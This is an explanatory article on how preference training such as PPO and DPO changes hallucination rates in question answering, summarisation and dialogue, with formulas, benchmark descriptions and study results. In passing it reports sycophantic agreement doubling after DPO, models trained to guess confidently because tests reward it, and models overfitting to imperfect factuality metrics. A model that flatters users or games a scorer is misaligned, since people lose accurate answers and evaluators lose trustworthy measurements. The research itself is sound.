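# How preference training changes hallucination in question answering, summarisation and dialogue

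## What are hallucination and preference training?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Hallucination usually means content that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. Preference training is a late stage in building a chat assistant. People or other models compare two or more answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they judged better. They may prefer an answer because it is clearer, more complete or more polite, as well as more accurate, so the training doesn't necessarily make the model more truthful. Experiments have found that it reduces hallucination on some tasks and increases it on others.

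### Factuality errors and faithfulness errors

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where researchers used it for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. Once models could answer questions without a document, the term also came to cover factual mistakes. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides these uses into two kinds, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the same division.

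A factuality error is a false statement about the world. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and answers that Haruki Murakami won it for his novels about alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse, but Murakami does write such novels, so one answer can contain both true and false claims.

A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied document or conversation does not support, whether or not it is true. In another of their examples, a news article reports that a company called TechCorp took in $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and the model's summary has TechCorp exceeding expectations. This error contradicts the source, which makes it "intrinsic" in the older terminology. Had the summary added the correct name of TechCorp's auditor, which the article never mentions, the error would be "extrinsic":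 true, perhaps, but impossible to confirm from the article. (Huang and colleagues also count ignored instructions and faulty algebra as faithfulness problems. The narrower sense, support in the supplied text, is enough for summaries and conversations.)

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of corrected conversations, has a good example from dialogue. A user says they would love to learn to surf but are terrified of sharks, and asks whether the bot surfs. The bot has been given one sentence from Wikipedia defining surfing. In the original reply, it claims to love surfing. In the corrected reply, it says that a virtual bot cannot surf, then gives information from the Wikipedia sentence.

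Which kind of error matters depends on what the model has to go on.

| Task | What the model has to go on | What settles whether a claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering without documents | Its memory: whatever training left in its parameters | Facts about the world |
| Summarisation | The whole document | The document, even against outside knowledge |
| Dialogue with a supplied passage | The passage and the conversation so far | The passage and, on some definitions, the earlier turns |

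Whether an answer counts as a hallucination can depend on the standard used. Liu and colleagues describe a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open questions would call it correct. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can therefore improve on tests of faithful summarising while getting worse on tests of factual accuracy.

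Of the three tasks, dialogue has the least settled definition of hallucination. The formal definition of Dziri and colleagues requires the supplied knowledge to entail the reply, and earlier turns do not count as support. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) tests models on the same dataset with a judge that accepts facts from either the passage or the conversation. Under that rule, if a bot invents something in its second turn and repeats it in its fifth, the repetition counts as faithful even though it is still wrong. This is a practical concern because, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), the problem of ungrounded claims worsens over a conversation as early errors lead to later ones.

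Liu and colleagues would reserve "hallucination" for a wrong internal picture of the world and exclude cases where a model is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. Their formal test cannot exclude these cases, because it checks only whether the output contains a false claim. A wider definition that includes them is more useful here, because preference training may well change how readily a model asserts things without changing what it has stored.

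### From pretraining to preference pairs

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. According to Huang and colleagues, the model acquires grammar, world knowledge and reasoning ability at this stage. It relies on what it learned in pretraining when it answers questions without being given documents. But a pretrained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions and may follow one with another question.

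The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to predict example responses to a set of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made the recipe standard. OpenAI fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from a team of about 40 contractors. SFT trains the model to copy the faults in its examples too. The conversations that Dziri and colleagues corrected came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which people wrote the bot's lines, and their audit found hallucination in 71.4% of those lines. They cite earlier work in which GPT-2, after training on the same data, amplified the hallucination by around 20%. SFT can therefore change how much a model hallucinates before the developer collects any preferences.

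The next step is to collect preference pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave six pairs for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine. Any two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so a different labeller could have reversed more than a quarter of the comparisons.

Many new projects use feedback from models or ready-made reward models instead of human labellers, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some pairs are labelled without comparing the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model Olmo 3, the response from a 32-billion-parameter model counts as the better one and the response from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the worse. Lambert adds that in conversations, labellers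 normally compare only replies to the last prompt, so they don't judge statements in earlier turns.

### Turning preferences into a training signal

Developers can train a language model on preferences in two main ways. They can train a reward model and then optimise the language model against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), or they can use DPO (direct preference optimisation), which needs no separate reward model. Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which each answer has a hidden score and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

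A reward model is a network, typically built from the SFT model, that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that $y_w$ wins is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores 2 higher, the chance is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding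 100 to every score doesn't change it, and no particular score marks the line between true and false.

The next step trains the language model to score well:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ now supplies only prompts, and the model writes the answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that $\pi_\theta$ produces. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalised.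 An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

The PPO algorithm optimises this objective by sampling answers, scoring them, and shifting probability towards those that score better than expected, with a cap on the size of each update. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected score. Newer algorithms such as GRPO drop the critic and instead compare several answers to the same prompt. Learned reward models are still in use; *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, runs GRPO against one. InstructGPT also added the term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(x)]$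 to the objective to limit drops in performance on standard language benchmarks. The expectation is over pretraining text, and $\gamma$ is the term's weight.

DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known form of the best possible model for a given reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to estimate in practice, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt,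 so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

All symbols mean the same as before, and $D$ is again a fixed set of comparisons. The reward model's score is replaced by a measure of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the reference model. Each update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

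### Where truth comes in

None of these formulas has a term for truth; they use only prompts, answers, probabilities, scores and a record of which answer won. If the labels were swapped in a dataset where the accurate answer always wins, the same equations would train the model towards the inaccurate answers. The KL penalty doesn't guard against inaccuracy either, because it keeps the model close to whatever the SFT model would have written, including its errors.

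In preference training, the only information about truth comes from which answer the judge preferred, and that information is limited. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often merely better than its rival, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to consider truthfulness. When the criteria conflicted, however, they prioritised helpfulness to the user in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

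InstructGPT's comparisons were general preference pairs, in which the preferred answer won on overall quality or helpfulness. Researchers can also build factuality preference pairs, in which the preferred answer won for being more accurate or better supported. *FaithDial* could supply such pairs because it contains hallucinated and corrected versions of the same turn, though Dziri and colleagues, writing before DPO existed, used them to train a detector of hallucinated replies. The reward-model loss and the DPO loss both work unchanged with either kind of pair.

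Verifiable-reward training replaces the judge with a program that checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running code against its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the objective in the same form as PPO's, including the KL penalty, except that the reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The reward therefore reflects correctness only in what the program checks. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) uses SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards, and its checks cover mathematics and explicit constraints in the instructions, but not facts such as the birthplace in a biography. For open-ended quality, where no such checker exists, *Rufus-Air* uses a learned reward model.

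### Less hallucination than which model?

Whether preference training reduced hallucination can depend on which earlier model is used for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretrained model hallucinates in 40% of its answers, the SFT model in 20% and the model after preference training in 25%. The final rate is 15 points lower than the pretrained model's but 5 points higher than the SFT model's. Only the comparison with the SFT model isolates the effect of preference training, because the comparison with the pretrained model also includes the effect of SFT.

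The comparison with the pretrained model has another weakness. A pretrained model often doesn't attempt the task, which accounts for some of the made-up content in its "summaries". Ouyang and colleagues reduced this problem by also testing GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, and by using the SFT model as a second baseline. Their best-known figure still comes from a comparison with the pretrained model. On tasks such as summarisation, 21% of InstructGPT's outputs contained made-up information, against 41% of GPT-3's. The gains in truthfulness also did not appear at every model size.

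Comparing a model's scores after each training stage shows the effect of preference training more clearly. For the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues report almost no change in accuracy on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, with 55.7% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 55.4% after direct preference optimisation (DPO). But over the same step, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of how often a judge prefers its answers, rose from 30.4% to 49.8%. Comparison with the SFT model can also reveal harm. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model endorses a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled between SFT and DPO.

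Comparing a released model with its SFT baseline can measure more than the effect of preference training. InstructGPT's final stage, for example, included an extra pretraining term, so it trained on more than preferences. In recipes that end with verifiable rewards, the right comparison is between the SFT model and the checkpoint saved directly after preference training, because the released model has been trained further.

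## How is hallucination measured in each task?

Hallucination tests differ in what they count and in how they treat a model that declines to answer. Preference training can change how often a model declines and how much it writes, so a preference-trained model can score very differently from the SFT model even if both know the same things.

### Short answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* calls this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the text the model learned from. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another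 380 without testing them.

In the free-form version of TruthfulQA, the model writes an answer and a human judge decides whether it asserts anything false. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100% for truthfulness. The judge therefore also marks whether each answer is informative. The best GPT-3 setup was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

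In the multiple-choice version, the tester computes the probability that the model assigns to each true and false reference answer, then divides the total for the true answers by the total for all of them. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and the only false one has 0.03, the score is 0.5. The model doesn't write an answer, so it cannot abstain, and training that only makes it more cautious could raise its free-form score without changing its multiple-choice score.

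*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts TruthfulQA among the tests that modern models have saturated. Its questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a high score may partly reflect memorisation. When Lin and colleagues had outsiders check samples of the questions, they disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, though some of these disagreements were probably the checkers' own mistakes. The test covers popular myths, so it measures whether a model repeats common false claims rather than whether it invents facts, such as the birthplace of an obscure painter.

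SimpleQA is aimed at obscure facts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how OpenAI built its 4,326 questions:

1. A human trainer writes a question with a single, unchanging answer and links to a page that supports it.
2. The trainer looks at four responses from OpenAI models and keeps the question only if at least one is wrong.
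3. Another trainer answers the question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI drops the question if the two disagree.
4. At test time, a grading model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

A hedged wrong answer still counts as incorrect. This makes sense given *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), in which 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, scoring 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

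Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable sources conflict. Haas and colleagues also found that 119 questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that nearly a third of all the answers are dates. They removed near-duplicates, reconciled conflicting sources and rebalanced the topics, which left 1,000 questions. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Under the old rules, the grader had marked a model wrong for saying Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018 when the reference answer was 2,111,578. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) uses the same format in Chinese.

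### Four ways to count the same errors

When each response is graded as right, wrong or an abstention, the error rate can reasonably be defined in several ways. Suppose that a model is asked 100 questions and gets 50 right and 40 wrong, abstaining on 10. After training, it gets 45 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 40. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if it had instead abstained at random on half of the questions it used to answer.

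| | Before | After | Random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 50 / 40 / 10 | 45 / 15 / 40 | 25 / 20 / 55 |
| Errors per question | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 44% | 25% | 44% |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 80% | 27% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 25% |

The trained model looks much better on every error rate and slightly worse on accuracy. It may not have learned any new facts, but it has gained some ability to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. The rate of errors per attempted answer shows this most directly, because random abstention leaves it at 44%. The rate of errors among questions not answered correctly doesn't distinguish the trained model from the one that abstains at random, but accuracy does, so no single figure is enough.

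All of this matters when reading published figures, because "hallucination rate" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it for errors per question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use it for errors among questions not answered correctly, with partly correct answers included in the denominator. OpenAI's page gives SimpleQA results for two real models that resemble the invented example. Its o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Errors per question fell by almost two-thirds, from 75% to 26%, but errors per attempted answer fell only from 76% to 54%. (These are separate models, so preference training alone may not explain the gap.)

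Combining the grades into one number doesn't settle the matter. SimpleQA's summary figure is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. With $c$ correct answers, $A$ attempts and $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{A+N}$$

One more guess adds 1 to $A$ and, on average, adds its chance of being right to $c$. The expected score rises whenever that chance is greater than $F/2$. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score rewards guessing and suggest subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer instead. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 9, a model scores above zero only when more than 90% of its attempts are right, and no model they tested achieved this.

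*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination persists partly because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers optimise models to guess. AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, is one response. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and the main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. In the invented example, that score rises from 10 to 30. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right. The figures for Claude 4.5 Haiku were 16% and 26%.

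### Long answers

A biography can contain thirty claims, some true and some false, so a single mark for the whole answer says little. Even a sentence is often too large a unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Their method works on individual claims:

1. Ask the model for a biography of a named person, and set aside any refusal.
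2. Split the biography into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
3. Check each statement against Wikipedia.
4. Divide the number of supported statements by the total, then average over the people the model wrote about.

The resulting claim precision, based on human checking, was 42.5% for InstructGPT and 58.3% for ChatGPT. Step 1 excludes refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the requests while InstructGPT declined only 0.5%, so part of ChatGPT's lead may come from skipping people it had little information about.

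FActScore does not penalise omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing three safe sentences. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. The score also doesn't show how many false claims a model makes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 wrote 61 claims per biography to ChatGPT's 37, so it must have produced more false claims as well as more true ones. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims beside the score. FLAME, a later study of factuality training, reports counts of correct and incorrect claims.

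Support in Wikipedia is also a proxy for truth. PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant, wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. Wikipedia doesn't mention any donations, so the claim counted as unsupported, though it may be true. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, keeps the assumptions that every claim matters equally and that whether the source supports a claim is indisputable. These assumptions are reasonable for dates of birth, but much less so for a claim about an artist's influence.

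LongFact, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2024, extends the approach to 38 topics. Its checker, SAFE, splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, and runs Google searches to decide whether the results support it. LongFact also gives credit for length. If an answer has $S$ supported and $U$ unsupported claims, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a reader is assumed to want, then

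$$P=\frac{S}{S+U},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is claim precision and $R_K$ is a rough measure of coverage. The score depends heavily on the choice of $K$. With $K=100$, an answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported claims has a precision of 80% and scores 0.53. An answer with 80 supported and 40 unsupported claims scores 0.73, even though it has four times as many unsupported claims and a precision of 67%. So if preference training makes answers longer, the same model can score worse on FActScore and better on LongFact. Test prompts can add to this effect. *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE in telling the model to give as many details and examples as possible, which users seldom do.

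### Summaries and other answers based on a document

Most automatic scorers for summaries count a statement as supported if it follows from the document (entailment). A good scorer should give the faulty TechCorp summary a low mark.

FactCC (2020) is a classifier trained on artificial errors, which were made by taking sentences from documents and corrupting some of them, for instance by swapping a name or a number or adding a negation. AlignScore (2023) was trained on a wider range of existing datasets, including question answering and fact verification as well as entailment. It cuts the document into chunks, scores each sentence of the summary against the chunk that supports it best, and averages the results.

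AlignScore and FactCC can score the same summaries very differently, and the choice between them can change which model looks better. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts. Their SFT model scored 89.2 on AlignScore and 64.2 on FactCC. Of two models that were trained further, one scored higher on AlignScore (91.6 to 89.9) and the other scored higher on FactCC (76.6 to 72.1).

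Their results also depend on the decoding method, which is how text is generated from the model's probabilities. The figures above come from beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and picks the most probable. When Choi and colleagues instead had the SFT model take the most probable token at each step, AlignScore fell to 83.5 and FactCC to 53.5. The scores changed by 6 to 11 points without any training, so a comparison of a model before and after training needs to use the same decoding method for both.

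Vectara's HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) is another classifier of this kind. It takes a document and a summary and returns a consistency score between 0 and 1. Vectara uses it for a public leaderboard on which every model summarises the same documents. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below a threshold. Each summary is counted as a whole, so a summary with one unsupported claim can count the same as a summary with five.

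None of these scorers measures how well a summary covers the document, so a summary that copies two sentences word for word counts as fully supported. Very short summaries also have fewer chances to contain errors. FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced at the end of 2024, deals with part of this problem. Each item has a document, which can be very long, and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. Judge models first disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining responses. The judges come from several developers, which limits the effect of any one model favouring its own style. The requests include questions and rewriting tasks as well as summaries, so the score doesn't measure summarisation alone.

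Dialogue has no standard scorer for hallucination. Researchers mostly adapt the methods above, checking each reply against the supplied passage, with or without the earlier turns. HalluHard, from Fan and colleagues, is a recent test for multi-turn conversations.

### Recognising a hallucination and avoiding one

HaluEval (2023) covers question answering, summarisation and dialogue in one benchmark. Its main test measures how well a model recognises hallucinations in these tasks, without having the model perform them. ChatGPT wrote plausible but hallucinated versions of correct outputs. The model under test sees either the correct version or the hallucinated one and says whether it contains a hallucination, so guessing is right about half the time.

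HaluEval measures recognition, and a model can be good at recognising errors and still produce them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report something close to this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which was meant. They also asked about the relevant facts separately. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many of the errors came from models that had answered the separate factual questions correctly. A rise in a HaluEval score after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the model hallucinates less in its own writing. HaluEval's fake examples also all come from one 2023 model, ChatGPT, so a model could learn to spot ChatGPT's writing patterns instead of its errors.

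Hallucination research generally lacks a good cross-task test. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) note in *Hallucinations in LLMs* that hallucination benchmarks often cover a single task and usually are not based on verifiable external knowledge.

### How well automatic scorers agree with people

Human checking is expensive (about $4 per biography for Min and colleagues), so nearly all large comparisons use a model as the grader. Model graders are most reliable on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses and disagreed with the grader on two. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3, to label TruthfulQA answers as true or false. It matched human labels 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training.

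These figures may be too favourable for today's chat models. Haas and colleagues ran the SimpleQA grader ten times on the same responses and examined those that received inconsistent grades. Many were long answers with extra information, approximate numbers or soft refusals, and preference training can encourage all these habits. Their revised instructions tell the grader to ignore extra material and to mark an answer as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one.

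For long answers, automatic and human judgements agree well on average scores but less well on single claims. Human annotators also disagree with each other on some claims. Two of Min and colleagues' annotators gave the same label to 96% of InstructGPT's claims and 88% of PerplexityAI's. The best version of the automatic checker for each model came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no version was best for all three models. One based on the open model LLaMA was off by 0.4 points on ChatGPT's biographies and 9.9 points on PerplexityAI's. Using ChatGPT as the checker made judgements of single claims more accurate, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so it tended to overestimate how factual the models were.

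*FactAlign* compared its own Wikipedia-based checker with SAFE. The two checkers' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims, so they agreed less on unsupported claims, which matter more for hallucination. Both checkers are automatic and could share the same errors.

A constant error in the scorer has little effect on a comparison of models before and after preference training, because it affects both models, but an error that depends on writing style can bias the result. If a scorer misses a larger share of false claims in fluent, detailed prose, and preference training makes prose more fluent and detailed, the score will improve even if the number of false claims stays the same. A difference of a few points on an automatic scorer is therefore weak evidence without a human check of both models' outputs.

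Using the scorer in training adds a further risk. Choi and colleagues mention earlier work that used FActScore to choose the preferred answers in preference pairs, and warn that a model can overfit to an imperfect metric. A gain on FActScore after such training is less convincing than a gain on a different measure or in human evaluation.

### What can be compared

Raw hallucination rates from different tasks can't be ranked against each other, partly because the people who build each test choose how hard it is. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one of its models got wrong, and Haas and colleagues also favoured the hardest ones. When Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT on writing biographies, its claim precision was about 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure, so the overall result depended on which people they chose.

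The unit of counting matters just as much. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong and its errors are independent, about 64% of its 20-claim answers will contain at least one error. These two rates differ only because one counts claims and the other counts answers, so they are not evidence that the model hallucinates more in one task than in another.

Results can differ even when two tests cover the same facts. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for facts singly and then as parts of larger questions. The answers differed systematically. A correct answer also made the next one more likely to be correct, and likewise for errors. A model's SimpleQA score therefore doesn't predict how accurate its biographies will be.

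The direction of change can be compared across tasks. If a model makes fewer errors on SimpleQA after preference training but its summaries contain more unsupported claims, it is fair to say that the training helped on one task and hurt on the other, provided that each comparison kept the prompts, decoding method and scorer the same. The sizes of the changes can't be compared, since a 5-point gain on AlignScore and a 5-point gain in claim precision are in different units. Even the direction can depend on the measure, as in the invented example, where errors and accuracy both fell. A sound comparison therefore needs the abstention rate as well as the error rate for short answers, and the length of the text or the number of claims for long answers and summaries.

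## Does preference training make short factual answers more truthful?

Experiments have found that preference training can make short factual answers either more or less truthful, sometimes on the same test. The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines and partly because their judges rewarded different things.

### A controlled experiment that found a loss

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four open models: Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. They used about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a general-purpose set of conversations. They first ran SFT on the preferred replies, then ran PPO and DPO separately on each resulting model. The reward model for PPO scored the preferred reply higher in 69% of held-out comparisons.

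At each training stage, the model was given all 817 TruthfulQA questions, each with four or five options, and asked to repeat the correct one. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and two methods, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused most of the fall.

Li and colleagues don't say whether the 25% drop in truthfulness is relative or in percentage points, but their other averages are relative. On their ethics test, the rate at which models failed to flag a wrong action fell from 56.8% to 38.3% after PPO and to 40.3% after DPO. The average drop is 17.5 points, or 31% of the starting rate, which matches the 31% improvement they report. The truthfulness figure is almost certainly relative too, so a model that started at 32% would end at 24%, not 7%.

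The 25% figure also compares the final models with the pretrained ones. SFT caused most of the loss in truthfulness, so PPO and DPO account for the smaller part. But the SFT stage copied replies from the preference data, so the data may be at fault even where the preference algorithms are not. One example that Li and colleagues identify as harmful to truthfulness asks for the best-selling candy in the US. One reply says that there's a lot of candy and asks what kind the user means, and the other says that the sales data isn't public. Neither names a candy, so the comparison contains no information about the right answer.

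They also used influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to the change. These functions approximate how the model's test loss would change if one example carried more weight. For the SFT stage of Pythia-6.9B, the average contribution to the change in truthfulness was 0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1. They interpret a low average to mean that a few examples cause most of the change, and suggest removing those examples from the data.

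This experiment is weak evidence about current chat models, partly because the models it tested are small and old. Random guessing would score 20–25%, so a weak model's score can fall only a little before it is close to chance. The test also requires the model to copy an option exactly. The pretrained Pythia-1.4B failed to repeat any option 8.2% of the time, though Llama-7B never failed. If training on chatty replies made models worse at copying, accuracy would fall without any change in their factual knowledge. In the paper's sample output, the model gives the number of one option but the text of another with the opposite meaning. The test also gives no credit for caution, because the model has to choose an option.

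Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier work found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy. That finding is about model size, so it only weakly supports a claim about the effect of training.

### Gains on the same test

Tülu 3, the open recipe from Lambert and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers published scores after each stage. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 46.8 on TruthfulQA after SFT and 56.1 after DPO. Its accuracy on PopQA, which tests short factual questions, was 29.3% at both stages, and the 405-billion-parameter version's result was also flat. So DPO made the model less likely to favour a popular misconception, but there is no sign that it improved recall of obscure facts.

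The preference data may explain why Tülu 3's score rose while Pythia's fell. Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses on four criteria, two of which (honesty and truthfulness) concerned truth; the others were helpfulness and instruction-following. The scoring also differs. Tülu 3's score is the share of probability assigned to the true reference answers, which can rise if the model assigns more probability to answers it already favoured, so a 9-point gain does not mean that it answered 9% more questions correctly.

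OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also reports a gain on TruthfulQA. The pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but the model was much better after preference training. OpenAI had collected ChatGPT answers that users flagged as false and used them to gather extra comparisons for its reward models. The result is therefore stronger evidence for preference training that targets factual errors than for training on general preference pairs. Because the comparison is with the pretrained model, the gain also includes whatever SFT contributed. InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA were smaller and depended on model size.

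### Confidence before and after training

Preference training can also change the confidence a model assigns to its answers. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it assigns a probability of 80% are right. Researchers usually report the expected calibration error, which they calculate by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

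The best-known measurement, now dated, comes from the same GPT-4 report. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after PPO, about ten times as large.

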